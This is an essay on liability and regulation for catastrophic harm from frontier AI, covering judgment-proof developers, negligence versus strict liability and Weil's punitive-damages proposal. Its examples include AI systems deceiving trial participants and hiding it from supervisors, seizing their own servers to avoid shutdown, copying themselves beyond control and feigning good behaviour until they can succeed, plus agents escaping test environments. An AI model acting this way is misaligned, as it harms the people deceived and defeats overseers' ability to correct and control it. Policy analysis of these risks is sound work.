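Suppose a frontier developer has $500 billion to lose and runs a 0.1% risk each year of a disaster that would cost $5 trillion. (All figures are invented.) The expected harm is $5 billion a year, so a precaution that halved the risk would be worth $2.5 billion a year to society. The developer's own expected loss would fall only from $500 million to $250 million a year, so it would pay at most $250 million a year for the precaution. If the precaution costs between $250 million and $2.5 billion a year, the developer won't buy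 it, even though society would be better off if it did.

A poorer company, with $50 billion at stake, would pay at most $25 million for the same precaution. Shavell proved that under strict liability, companies with more assets take more care, and a company with few enough assets takes none.

### Strict liability and negligence with limited assets

Now let the precaution cost $400 million a year. The developer compares these totals:

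| Choice | Yearly cost under strict liability | Yearly cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the precaution | $500 million in expected liability | $500 million in expected liability |
| Take the precaution | $400 million + $250 million in expected liability = $650 million | $400 million |

The developer takes the precaution under negligence but skips it under strict liability. Under strict liability, the precaution only lowers the developer's chance of losing everything, whereas under negligence a developer that took due care owes nothing even if the disaster happens. Shavell concluded that this makes the judgment-proof problem less pronounced under negligence.

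Under negligence, the developer would spend up to $500 million on the precaution, twice as much as under strict liability, but the precaution would be worth buying at any price up to $2.5 billion. A court might also require several precautions at once. If their combined cost exceeded $500 million, the developer would do better to ignore the standard and risk bankruptcy.

Neither rule does much to prevent or delay the release of a dangerous system. With the precaution in place, the system costs society $2.9 billion a year, which is $400 million for the precaution plus $2.5 billion in remaining expected harm. If the developer captures all the benefits, it should run the system only if those benefits exceed $2.9 billion. Under negligence, it will run the system if they exceed $400 million. Strict liability normally corrects this by making the company pay for the remaining harm, but because the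 disaster here is ten times larger than the company, it raises the threshold only to $500 million.

Economists dispute whether strict liability or negligence produces more care. Shavell's ranking, which favors negligence, assumes that care takes effort instead of money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability produces more care if care costs money. Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, describes a related effect in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). A company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on safety to its victims anyway, so limited assets make safety spending slightly cheaper. The effect is tiny when disasters are rare. In the example, the developer would have lost the $400 million anyway in only 0.05% of years, so the discount is $200,000.

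### What the court has to know

The result for negligence holds only if courts know the right standard of care. If a court has never heard of the $400 million precaution, or wrongly thinks it unnecessary, the developer can skip it and still owe nothing.

The court also has to find out whether the developer took the precaution. Suppose a developer that skips the precaution has a 70% chance of being found negligent after a disaster. Its expected liability is then $350 million instead of $500 million, which is less than the cost of the precaution, so the developer skips it. In this example, a negligence rule would lead the developer to take the precaution only if the chance of being found negligent were above 80%.

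Juries that wrongly blame careful developers also weaken the incentive to take precautions. If a developer expects a 50% chance that a jury will blame it even if it is careful, taking the precaution costs $400 million plus $125 million in expected liability, which is more than the $500 million it expects to lose by being careless. A jury looking back at thousands of deaths may well be inclined to find that someone was careless.

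These conditions are hard to meet for frontier AI, where, as Calo told Axios, nobody has settled what reasonable care means. Developers also control much of the evidence. In the formal model in Chan (2026), *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, the best rule might be negligence, strict liability or no liability, depending on the record available to the court. But developers can design the record as well as the product, which Chan calls "algorithmic defensive design". Chan's subject is medical AI, but a frontier developer faces the same temptation to choose the precautions that will look best in court.

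*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts add a malfunction doctrine to negligence, similar to the AI LEAD Act's rule that lets courts infer a defect. In the example, the doctrine would raise the chance of catching a careless developer above 70%, but it might also raise the chance of blaming a careful one.

Strict liability avoids these problems because the court does not have to judge the precautions. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group with a model bill on the subject, expects strict liability to give frontier developers "a powerful incentive" to make models safe before release. Shavell's model supports this for losses the developer could pay, but a $500 billion company that could cause a $5 trillion loss has only a tenth of the incentive it should have.

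### What developers have to lose

A real company could be worth the $500 billion in the example, depending on what is counted. Victims can collect only cash and assets that can be sold. Owners can lose much more, because bankruptcy also takes away the profits they expected in later years. Trout draws this point from the economists Evans and Gilpatric and considers its omission a serious gap in the simple model.

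A company can be valued at far more than it could pay in damages, and OpenAI is an example. It reportedly raised $11 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The new investors bought less than 1% of the company, and the valuation assumes that every other share is worth what they paid. Two months earlier, investors had offered a price that valued OpenAI at $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). Most of this value depends on hopes of future profits, and few people would buy shares on those hopes after a disaster with trillions of dollars in claims.

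Anthropic's finances became public when it filed to list its shares in October. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. The filing shows a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), but the loss is a poor measure of the company's ability to pay. Mowshowitz attributes it to an accounting rule that records a loss when the company's notes gain value, as they did when its stock rose. Cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

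The company has also committed to buying computing power. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $441 billion, presumably by a narrower count.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are better able to pay large damages than either laboratory. In mid-2025, Trout found that each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the low trillions. Trout asked whether AI developers could pay an unexpected $20 billion, which is about the most that commercial insurers could cover. The four large companies almost certainly could, but Trout thought that many startups could not and was unsure about OpenAI.

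That assessment is out of date for the leading laboratories. Anthropic could now pay $20 billion from cash, and OpenAI could probably raise it. The judgment-proof problem mostly concerns smaller developers for a disaster of that size, but it concerns every developer, including Alphabet, for a $5 trillion disaster. Anthropic's cash would cover less than 3% of such a loss.

The next table shows how much a company would pay for the precaution in the example, depending on how much it has to lose. The precaution is still worth $2.5 billion a year to society.

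| Amount at stake | Most it would pay under strict liability | Most it would pay under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $131 billion (Anthropic's cash) | $66 million | $131 million |
| $500 billion (the example) | $250 million | $500 million |
| $1.25 trillion (OpenAI's valuation) | $625 million | $1.25 billion |
| $3 trillion (a very large technology company) | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

If OpenAI's owners really have $1.25 trillion to lose, strict liability is enough to make them buy the $400 million precaution. If they have $3 trillion to lose, a negligence rule produces the right amount of care, even though the company still could not pay for the disaster. The company might pay up to $3 billion to escape liability, and a court weighing costs and benefits would never demand a precaution costing more than $2.5 billion. Shavell proved the general result that under negligence, companies start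 taking the right amount of care before they can afford the whole loss.

### Limited liability, subsidiaries and bankruptcy

Shareholders have limited liability, which means they can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's debts. Someone with $10,000 in Microsoft shares can lose at most $10,000, even if the company owes trillions. Trout thought Elon Musk's laboratory, xAI, was better able to pay than other startups, partly because Musk was worth about $374 billion at the time. But limited liability also protects very rich owners, so victims generally could not take Musk's own money just because he owned shares. He would have to choose to put more money into the company, which he would do only if he wanted to save it.

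The same rule protects parent companies. Suppose a technology company worth $3 trillion trained its models in a subsidiary with $2 billion in assets. If the subsidiary caused a $20 billion disaster, victims could normally collect only the $2 billion. They could get more if the parent had itself been careless, or if a court "pierced the corporate veil" and held the parent responsible for the subsidiary's debts. Courts rarely do this, and mostly when a parent has abused the separation between itself and its subsidiary. A large parent therefore improves deterrence only if victims can reach its assets.

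If the developer goes bankrupt, lenders with collateral, such as a mortgage on a data center, are paid first. Accident victims usually share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. If Anthropic lost a $200 billion judgment and its computing suppliers also had valid claims of $200 billion for broken contracts, the victims would get half of the $131 billion, or about 33 cents on the dollar.

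Before anything goes wrong, owners can make this worse by having the company borrow against its data centers and pay the money out as dividends. The lenders' claims then come before the victims', and the owners have less left in the company to lose.

Shavell considered extending liability to a company's parent and other connected parties. He thought this would reduce risk to the extent that those parties have their own assets and can control what the company does. The AI LEAD Act's provision on deployers follows the same logic, though a small deployer has neither the assets nor the control.

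The legal scholar Benjamin Friedman would instead make frontier developers share the damages that a bankrupt competitor could not pay. He models this "shared residual liability" on the associations through which insurers cover a failed insurer's claims (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). The money available to victims would grow with the number of solvent developers, and each developer would have a reason to worry about its competitors' safety. But a developer that caused a disaster would still lose no more than its own assets, so its incentive to prevent one would improve only if the others found a way to pressure it.

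A law could also bar companies from operating if they lack a minimum amount of assets. Shavell pointed out that this would shut down some businesses worth having. A chemical plant might be able to cause millions of dollars of damage but have an expected harm of only $100,000. The law could bar an owner who would gladly pay that amount but doesn't have millions in assets. Mandatory insurance could avoid this problem if insurers can observe how careful the company is, a condition that matters a great deal for AI.

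### Delay, rivalry and personal stakes

In Shavell's model, the company knows the risk and cares only about money. Actual developers have other reasons to be more or less careful, even about disasters they could pay for.

Delay is one reason companies take less care. If a company discounts future costs by 15% a year and expects to pay damages eight years from now, it treats $250 million of expected liability as $82 million today. Managers may look even less far ahead. If the yearly risk of a disaster is 0.1%, an executive who stays for four years has a 99.6% chance of leaving before one happens. Trout quotes the sociologist John Downer, who argues that short tenures and quarterly earnings reports make it hard to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents.

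Optimism has a similar effect. A manager who thinks the risk is 0.01% instead of 0.1% will see a tenth of the benefit in any precaution. Overconfident people can also know the average risk and still believe that their own is lower. This would explain how the head of a laboratory can warn the public about AI and still trust the laboratory's own models. Expert opinion does little to correct this, because experts disagree so much. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median expert put the chance of an extinction-level event from AI at 5%, while a tenth of the experts put it at 25% or higher.

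Competition probably matters more than either delay or optimism. Friedman argues on Lawfare that the first company to release a highly capable model could gain enormous advantages, including a disproportionate share of the market. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims in its filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. A safety delay that cost OpenAI 1% of its valuation would cost $12.5 billion, but strict liability in the example would justify spending only $625 million.

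According to Trout, Evans and Gilpatric found that fear of bankruptcy can make a company more or less careful. Owners who mainly fear bankruptcy from an accident may take even more care than a company that could pay for all the harm it caused. Owners who mainly fear bankruptcy from business failure take less care than Shavell's model predicts. Trout placed the AI startups in the second group because in 2025 they were spending money quickly and depended on investors who expected rapid growth. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so it is less likely to run out of money soon, though it can still fall behind its competitors.

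Some managers may also expect the government to rescue their company. Trout thinks governments increasingly regard the industry as essential to the economy and national security, which would make it hard for them to let a leading developer fail. But a disaster could instead turn the public against AI and lead to strict regulation.

However, the people who run AI companies often own large stakes in them. A founder whose whole fortune is in one company has more to fear from its bankruptcy than a pension fund with diversified holdings. Founders may also stay longer than hired managers. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to control the company indefinitely through a special class of shares, so they may well still be in charge when today's decisions have their consequences.

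Concern for their reputations also gives developers a reason to take care. A disaster could drive away customers and bring regulation even if no victim won a lawsuit. However, much of this damage would fall on competitors, as it did on other American nuclear companies after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore still take too little care.

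For losses that cannot be compensated, the fear of dying may be the strongest personal motive for caution. An executive who believes that a model could kill everyone has a good reason to be careful whatever the courts do. But he may count only his own life and his family's. He may also think that a more reckless competitor will build the same system if he doesn't, so that slowing down would save nobody.

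Trout thinks these other forces matter more than limited assets. Trout's gut feeling is that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. Those amounts are small next to a trillion-dollar valuation. But if this intuition is right, making developers richer or better insured would not be enough to make them careful.

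### When regulation is better than liability

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to administer.

The best argument for using liability for frontier AI is the one Weil gave, that most of the expertise is inside the companies. But the companies' knowledge advantage is smaller for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents, because nobody has experience with an AI catastrophe and officials may know more than the companies do about terrorists or foreign hackers. Officials can also require companies to share what they know, as the FRONTIER Act would.

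Regulation has an advantage over liability when a developer could not pay for all the harm it might cause, and the advantage grows with the size of the disaster. A safety rule can make a developer take the $400 million precaution whether the developer has $5 billion or $5 trillion, as long as the penalty for ignoring the rule would cost more than the precaution.

The possibility that a lawsuit would fail also favors regulation. The families in the pathogen case might be unable to prove that the model caused the deaths, but an official would not need that proof to require a better filter before release.

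Administrative costs are a weak objection to regulating frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them to inspect. Liability is usually cheaper to administer, since courts act only after someone has been hurt, while inspectors have to check careful and careless companies alike. But even $10 million a year to inspect each developer would be small next to the $2.5 billion that the precaution in the example is worth.

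On balance, Shavell's test favors regulation for catastrophes from frontier AI, most clearly for losses that no developer could pay. But using both regulation and liability generally works best in a formal model from the same year, Shavell (1984), *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*. In the model, regulators make mistakes because they lack perfect information, while companies sometimes escape lawsuits or cannot pay, so neither system is always better. For example, a regulator could require the filters and security measures it understands, while the threat of lawsuits would give the developer a reason to fix dangers that only its own engineers had noticed.

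Recent economic models of the AI industry give mixed results on minimum safety standards. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), by Laufer and colleagues, one company makes a general-purpose system and another adapts it for a particular use. A weak standard can leave the final product less safe than no standard would. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, did not find this effect after adding competition and bargaining over prices. In Tsoy's analysis, a developer sells access to its AI system to competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The developer's extra safety work helps all of them, but its fees capture only part of the gain, so it may invest too little. A minimum standard increases safety spending, though a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market.

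Tsoy also considered making the developer liable for accidents and found similar results. This is weak evidence about catastrophes, which Tsoy deliberately left out of the model. The model covers frequent, smaller errors that more training data can reduce, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice about a canceled booking. The agency loses customers over such errors, so it will pay the developer to prevent them, but it has no such reason to pay for protecting strangers from a pathogen.

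Shavell's 1986 article points out that regulation also has a weakness, because a company that follows every rule does not have to pay for the harm that remains. It may therefore still run systems that are not worth their risk. In the example, a rule requiring the precaution would leave $2.5 billion of expected harm a year, and the developer would ignore almost all of it when deciding whether to release the model.

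## Punitive damages as a charge for risks that cannot be compensated

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes punitive damages as a way to charge developers for the risk of uncompensable losses before those losses occur. Courts would award these damages for near misses, which are limited accidents caused by the same kind of failure that could have caused a catastrophe. The developer would compensate the people it hurt and also pay for having risked a much larger disaster.

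Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous new drug. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its human supervisors. Some participants become seriously ill and sue. The company was lucky in a sense, because a system with more ambitious goals might have concealed its dishonesty until it could do far more damage. Weil argues that the company could not have known, when it released the system, that the failure would stay small.

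On the AXRP podcast, Weil gave another example, in which a system scams people online to gather resources and takes over its own server before anyone shuts it down. A developer could defend itself by proving it had good reason to be confident the system's goals were narrow, though Weil doubts many could prove this.

### Working out the award

Suppose that releasing the clinical trial system created a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $100 trillion loss. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the developer's expected payment should also be $1 billion. But the developer will pay only if a near miss happens and reaches a court. If the chance of that is 1 in 50, the award has to be $50 billion to make the expected payment $1 billion. In general, the award should equal the expected uncompensable loss divided by the chance of a compensable case.

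If 100 patients each have $2 million of injuries, compensation comes to $200 million and the punitive award is 250 times as large.

Weil's own published example does not divide by the probability of the accident. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), 100 trial participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The system also had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages. That amount is right only if the accident was certain to happen. If it had a 1 in 10 chance, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, so punitive damages should have totaled $20 billion.

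His general formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, can include the division:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff, and N is the total uncompensable harm expected from the defendant's conduct. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the same conduct. In the $50 billion example, a 1 in 50 chance of $200 million in injuries makes CT $4 million. The patients' combined compensation is $200 million, so CP / CT is 50 for the group. N is $1 billion, so the formula gives $50 billion in total punitive damages.

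However, Weil also writes that a jury could find CT by adding up the harm the system "has actually done". That total would be $200 million, so CP / CT would be 1 and the award would be $1 billion. The developer would then expect to pay only $20 million for a $1 billion risk. The proposal achieves its aim only if CT means the harm expected beforehand.

The last part of the formula assigns more of the punitive damages to accidents that resemble the catastrophe. EP is an elasticity that measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when precautions reduce the plaintiff's expected harm. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If the same precautions cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all compensable harms.

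For example, a medical model might deceive some patients and give others the wrong dose, with equal expected damages from each. If the elasticity is 0.8 for deception and 0.2 for dosing mistakes, the average is 0.5. A deceived patient would receive 1.6 times the standard punitive award, and one given the wrong dose would receive 0.4 times the standard award. The developer would still expect to pay $1 billion, but mostly for deception.

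### Estimating the catastrophe that did not happen

Juries routinely put a value on injuries, but N is much harder to estimate. Weil suggests estimating it from safety tests of the model. For each route to a catastrophe, some tests would estimate the chance that the model is capable of taking it, and others the chance that a capable model would do so. If there is a 1% chance that a model could copy itself beyond anyone's control, and a 0.1% chance that it would if it could, this route has a probability of 1 in 100,000. The total expected harm from all the tested routes is a minimum, because the testers will have missed some routes.

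The jury would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it at the time of release. Weil does not want the accident itself to change that estimate, since the developer did not know it would happen. But he also told AXRP that the way a system failed can reveal what its developer should have known. After three weeks of testimony about deceived patients, jurors may find it hard to consider the accident as evidence of what the developer should have known without also letting it raise their estimate of the risk.

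The court also has to decide which losses cannot be compensated. Weil's paper set the threshold at $1 trillion, far above what insurers now cover, but he would start with a lower figure and let companies prove they could insure more. A developer with a $100 billion policy would owe ordinary compensation for harms up to that amount, and only larger harms would count in calculating punitive damages.

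In almost every state, when someone is wrongfully killed, the family can sue for what it lost and the estate can sue for what the victim suffered before dying, but nobody can sue for the value of the life to the victim. Taken literally, this means that the damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero. Weil doubts that a court that accepted the rest of his argument would go that far, but he still wants legislatures to add the value of the lost life to the damages.

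The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a more mechanical rule, which would use a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone and raise damages by a set formula for each item that an accident involved. This would leave juries less discretion, but Weil objects that it weights every item equally and that many items are matters of degree. Weil would welcome a simpler formula if someone found one that tracked the risk well.

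### Earlier arguments for charging more than the plaintiff's loss

Dividing by the chance of a near miss has a precedent in economics. In 1998, Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that courts should multiply damages when wrongdoers often avoid being sued. Suppose a company's leaking tank does $50,000 of damage to each of four farms, but only one farmer traces the poison to its source. Paying that farmer $50,000 would make the company bear only a quarter of the harm, so the court would add $150,000 in punitive damages to make it bear the full $200,000.

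Weil applies the same arithmetic to a harder problem. An expert could measure the damage at the other three farms, but not the damage from a catastrophe that did not happen. The multiplier for the farms depends only on how often victims sue, while Weil's award also depends on the size and probability of the catastrophe.

In her 2003 article *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages*, the law professor Catherine Sharkey proposed treating part of a punitive award as compensation for people who were harmed by the same conduct but were not in court. That part would go into a fund for them instead of to the plaintiff. In the farm case, the other three farmers would get the $150,000.

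Societal damages would address a common complaint about Weil's proposal, that a patient with $2 million of injuries should not receive another $500 million. Weil agrees that plaintiffs need not keep the whole award. But Sharkey's argument concerns people who have already been hurt. A catastrophe that never happened has no victims for a fund to compensate, so the money would have to go to something else, such as safety research. Sharkey's work supports making a company pay for more than the plaintiff's loss, but gives less support for charging it for risk alone.

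### What the Supreme Court allows

Weil thinks plaintiffs in AI cases could seldom prove the malice or recklessness that punitive damages usually require. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, is more optimistic. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that a developer would "invite a punitive damages award" if it defended releasing a dangerous model by saying it had no way to reduce the risk. Much would depend on internal documents. An engineer's email warning that the clinical trial system had deceived its monitors would be good evidence of recklessness, but a chief executive's general remarks about the dangers of AI probably would not.

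The Constitution limits very large punitive damages, even against a reckless developer. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a jury found that a buyer had lost $4,000 because BMW sold him a repainted car as new. The Alabama courts approved $2 million in punitive damages, 500 times the loss, and the Supreme Court struck the award down. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compared with the actual or potential harm, and what penalties the law set for similar misconduct.

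In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a $145 million punitive award against an insurer that had refused to settle a claim against its customer. The compensation was $1 million. The Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process, and that an equal amount may be the limit when the compensation is already substantial. The Utah Supreme Court had defended the award partly by saying that State Farm would be punished in only 1 of every 50,000 cases. This was essentially Polinsky and Shavell's argument, but the U.S. Supreme Court did not accept it as a reason for exceeding the usual limits.

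*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) may be the most serious obstacle to Weil's proposal. A smoker's widow had won $79.5 million in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the case. Jurors may consider such harm only when judging how reprehensible the conduct was. Nearly everyone who would suffer in a $100 trillion catastrophe would not be a party to the patients' lawsuit.

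The patients could reply that courts may count potential harm. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But the Court said in *Philip Morris* that the potential harm had to be to the plaintiff. Even if a court counted the possible death of each of the 100 patients at $10 million, the potential harm would be $1 billion, and a $50 billion award would be 50 times that amount.

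In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), which arose from the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, the Supreme Court cut punitive damages from $2.5 billion to $507.5 million, the same amount as the compensatory damages. The Court based this limit on maritime law, which Congress can change, and not on the Constitution. Still, the decision suggests what the justices might think reasonable after a reckless accident with large compensatory damages.

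These limits would remove most of Weil's charge. The table shows their effect on the $200 million case, again assuming a 1 in 50 chance of a near miss.

| How the court sets the award | Punitive award | Developer's expected payment | Share of the $1 billion risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | $50 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| Nine times compensation | $1.8 billion | $36 million | 3.6% |
| Expected loss, without the division | $1 billion | $20 million | 2% |
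| Equal to compensation | $200 million | $4 million | 0.4% |

A cap also changes what the developer gains from being careful. Halving the catastrophic risk would lower the full award from $50 billion to $25 billion, but under the nine-times limit, the award would be $1.8 billion either way. The developer could reduce its punitive damages only by having fewer or smaller near misses.

Courts sometimes allow higher multiples of compensatory damages. After the Supreme Court sent the *Philip Morris* case back, Oregon's highest court upheld the $79.5 million punitive award, nearly 100 times the jury's compensatory award, and the decision stood. Weil acknowledges that courts are reluctant to approve high multiples but points out that some precedents support them.

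### What Congress could change

Congress could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness by creating a federal claim that allows punitive damages for ordinary negligence or for harm without fault. It could also write Weil's formula into the law. The AI LEAD Act does neither. Judges could change the malice rule, but Weil thinks they are unlikely to, and they can't do so until a suitable case arrives. A statute would influence developers before the first accident.

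Congress can't overrule the Supreme Court on due process, but a statute could make a large award easier to defend. One of the Court's concerns is fair notice of the penalties companies face, which Weil thinks a statute would largely provide. Civil penalties for similar conduct would also help, because courts applying *Gore* compare punitive awards with those penalties. The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty of $3.65 billion for violating an emergency order for a year would be a more useful comparison than a small fine, though it is far below $50 billion.

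The courts have also been more willing to uphold amounts that a legislature set in advance. In 1919, the Supreme Court upheld a $75 statutory penalty against a railway that had overcharged a passenger by 66 cents, a ratio of more than 100 to 1. Congress might therefore do better to set a schedule of damages for dangerous failures than to let each jury decide the amount. But the 1919 case involved a small penalty over a train fare, so it is weak support for a penalty of $50 billion.

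*Philip Morris* would be harder to avoid. Congress could describe the payment as a charge for creating risk instead of a punishment, or let the Attorney General sue on behalf of the public. It could also follow Sharkey and send most of the money to a public fund. These changes might overcome the objection that a few plaintiffs are collecting for harm to strangers. But the Supreme Court has held only that the Constitution's ban on excessive fines does not apply to punitive damages in purely private suits, so a developer could invoke the ban if the government sues or takes a share.

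The politics also look difficult. Weil admits that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, and that most laws called tort reform make it harder. Some state legislators have told him they are afraid to oppose the technology industry. He hopes that a future crisis will make stricter measures plausible, such as a ban on training larger models, and that paying for risk will then look moderate.

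### Juries, lawyers and the developer's own evidence

A jury would have to decide whether the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000, and the answer would change the award tenfold. Weil replies that juries do not have to be accurate in every case. A developer deciding whether to release a model cares about the average award it expects, so awards that are too high and too low cancel out. He adds that every safety policy depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how the system failed.

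The reply about averages works only if the developer can pay the high awards. Suppose the correct award is $50 billion, and juries are equally likely to choose $5 billion or $95 billion. A developer with $60 billion would pay $5 billion half the time and $60 billion the other half, an average of $32.5 billion. Appeals would make this worse, because federal judges can reduce an excessive jury award but can't increase one that is too low.

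The comparison with other policies also understates the difficulty of the jury's task. A regulator deciding whether to require a $400 million precaution that halves the risk only has to know whether the expected loss is above $800 million, while a jury setting punitive damages needs a figure for the expected loss itself.

Cristian Trout objects that punitive damages may not teach developers what to fix. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout calls punitive damages for related risks a "very oblique and noisy signal" and suspects that companies would find good lawyers a safer investment than good engineering. Trout would prefer the government to charge developers a fee before training, based on experts' estimates of the risk.

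The numbers support Trout's suspicion about lawyers. A developer can wait to hire them until after a near miss, so a $1 billion defense costs only $20 million in expectation. If the lawyers can halve the award, the developer's expected punitive damages fall from $1 billion to $500 million. The precaution that costs $400 million and halves the risk would then reduce expected punitive damages by only $250 million, rather than $500 million, so the developer would no longer buy it.

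Weil's answer about averages does not fully meet this objection, because good lawyers push awards in one direction. Plaintiffs with $50 billion at stake would probably hire excellent lawyers too, which might cancel much of the defense's advantage. But the awards would still be no more useful to engineers trying to work out which failure to prevent.

The proposal would also give developers another reason not to test carefully, because they run most of the tests that a jury could use to estimate N. Weil's standard covers what the developer "reasonably should have had" as well as what it knew, but a jury can't easily estimate the result of a test that nobody ran.

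Ramakrishnan suggests using extra damages to address this problem. A developer that harmed someone would owe more if it had failed to investigate and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent experts to look for that kind of risk. It would be far easier for a jury to decide whether the developer had hired those experts than to estimate the chance of extinction. These damages would encourage disclosure but would not make the developer bear the full cost of the risk, and Ramakrishnan thinks regulation would still be necessary.

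### Fewer near misses but the same catastrophe

A developer could reduce its near misses without making a catastrophe less likely, a worry Weil raised on AXRP. In the clinical trial example, the developer might block the system from contacting patients, which would stop this kind of deception but leave the system just as prone to deceive people elsewhere.

His formula is meant to remove the reward for such fixes. If the developer cuts the chance of a near miss from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100 without changing the catastrophic risk, the correct award doubles to $100 billion. The developer still expects to pay $1 billion, and it saves money on punitive damages only by reducing N. The elasticities help by assigning the largest awards to accidents that are hard to prevent without also making a catastrophe less likely.

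This works as long as the jury divides the intended charge by the chance of a near miss and the developer can pay the resulting award. If the jury didn't divide, halving the chance of a near miss would halve the developer's expected payment. But dividing makes the award grow as near misses become less likely, until it exceeds what the developer can pay. For an intended charge of $1 billion, Anthropic's $131 billion in cash would cover the award until the chance of a near miss fell to about 1 in 131. If Anthropic reduced that chance to 1 in 1,000 without making a catastrophe any less likely, the correct award would be $1 trillion, but the company would expect to pay about $131 million from its cash, 87% less than the intended charge.

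### When the award is larger than the company

Weil's proposal would impose punitive damages after a smaller accident, but a developer could still be judgment-proof. One with $5 billion could pay only a tenth of a $50 billion award. Ramakrishnan also points out that a company facing bankruptcy might rush out another dangerous model in the hope of earning enough to survive, since it would otherwise lose everything anyway.

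*Your AI Breaks It?* replies that near misses can be much more common than catastrophes. Weil writes that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a loss 1,000 times the insurable maximum. If there are only 10, they probably can't deter the most extreme risks. In the $50 billion example, there are 2,000 near misses for every catastrophe, so the punitive damages for each near miss are 1/2,000 of the $100 trillion.

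Punitive damages could charge developers for the risk of a disaster that killed a million people, a loss of $10 trillion. If there were 1,000 near misses for every such disaster, each award would be $10 billion, which several developers could pay.

The proposal could make developers pay for the full risk of many disasters that are too large to compensate, but for extinction it would usually charge them only a fraction of the risk. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, without counting future generations. Anthropic's cash would cover the award for a near miss only if there were more than 600,000 near misses for every extinction. If a release carried a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the award would have to be $80 billion even if a near miss was certain, and $4 trillion if the chance of a near miss was 1 in 50.

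### When there is no near miss

Punitive damages would not reduce the risk of a catastrophe that comes without any warning, because the developer would never expect to pay them, as Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability*. Since deterrence depends on what developers expect, a law could in principle work without a single award if developers expected near misses and took enough care to prevent them.

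Some routes to catastrophe seem likely to produce near misses. An agent that escapes from a test environment may well break into something small first, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Weil also argues that even if one system gives no warning, a slightly different one might, and a developer can't be sure in advance which kind it has built.

This argument is weakest for a capable system that deceives its developer. Such a system would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed, so the most dangerous systems might produce the fewest near misses. Likewise, a terrorist's first successful use of a model to make a pathogen might be the catastrophe itself. If near misses prove rare, Weil would consider requiring government approval before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does for new medicines.

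## Proposals for strict liability on frontier developers

Strict liability makes a developer liable more often, because it has to pay even for accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented, whereas punitive damages only raise the amount it owes once a court has found it liable. Victims of a frontier model would currently have to rely mostly on proving negligence, which is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*.

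Weil thinks negligence law requires too little of AI developers. Suppose OpenAI ran all the standard tests on a model before release, and a criminal then bypassed its safeguards and had it run an enormous internet scam. OpenAI would probably owe the victims nothing, even if its engineers had expected the safeguards to fail.

### What strict liability would add

In a negligence suit, a court can fault a developer only for skipping a precaution that somebody can name. Suppose $30 million of research would produce a better way to monitor AI agents and prevent $100 million of expected harm. No company has the method yet, so lacking it isn't negligent, and a developer that worries only about negligence suits has no reason to fund the research. A strictly liable developer would fund it, as long as it could pay the damages it would otherwise expect to owe. Weil argues that only strict liability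 creates this incentive.

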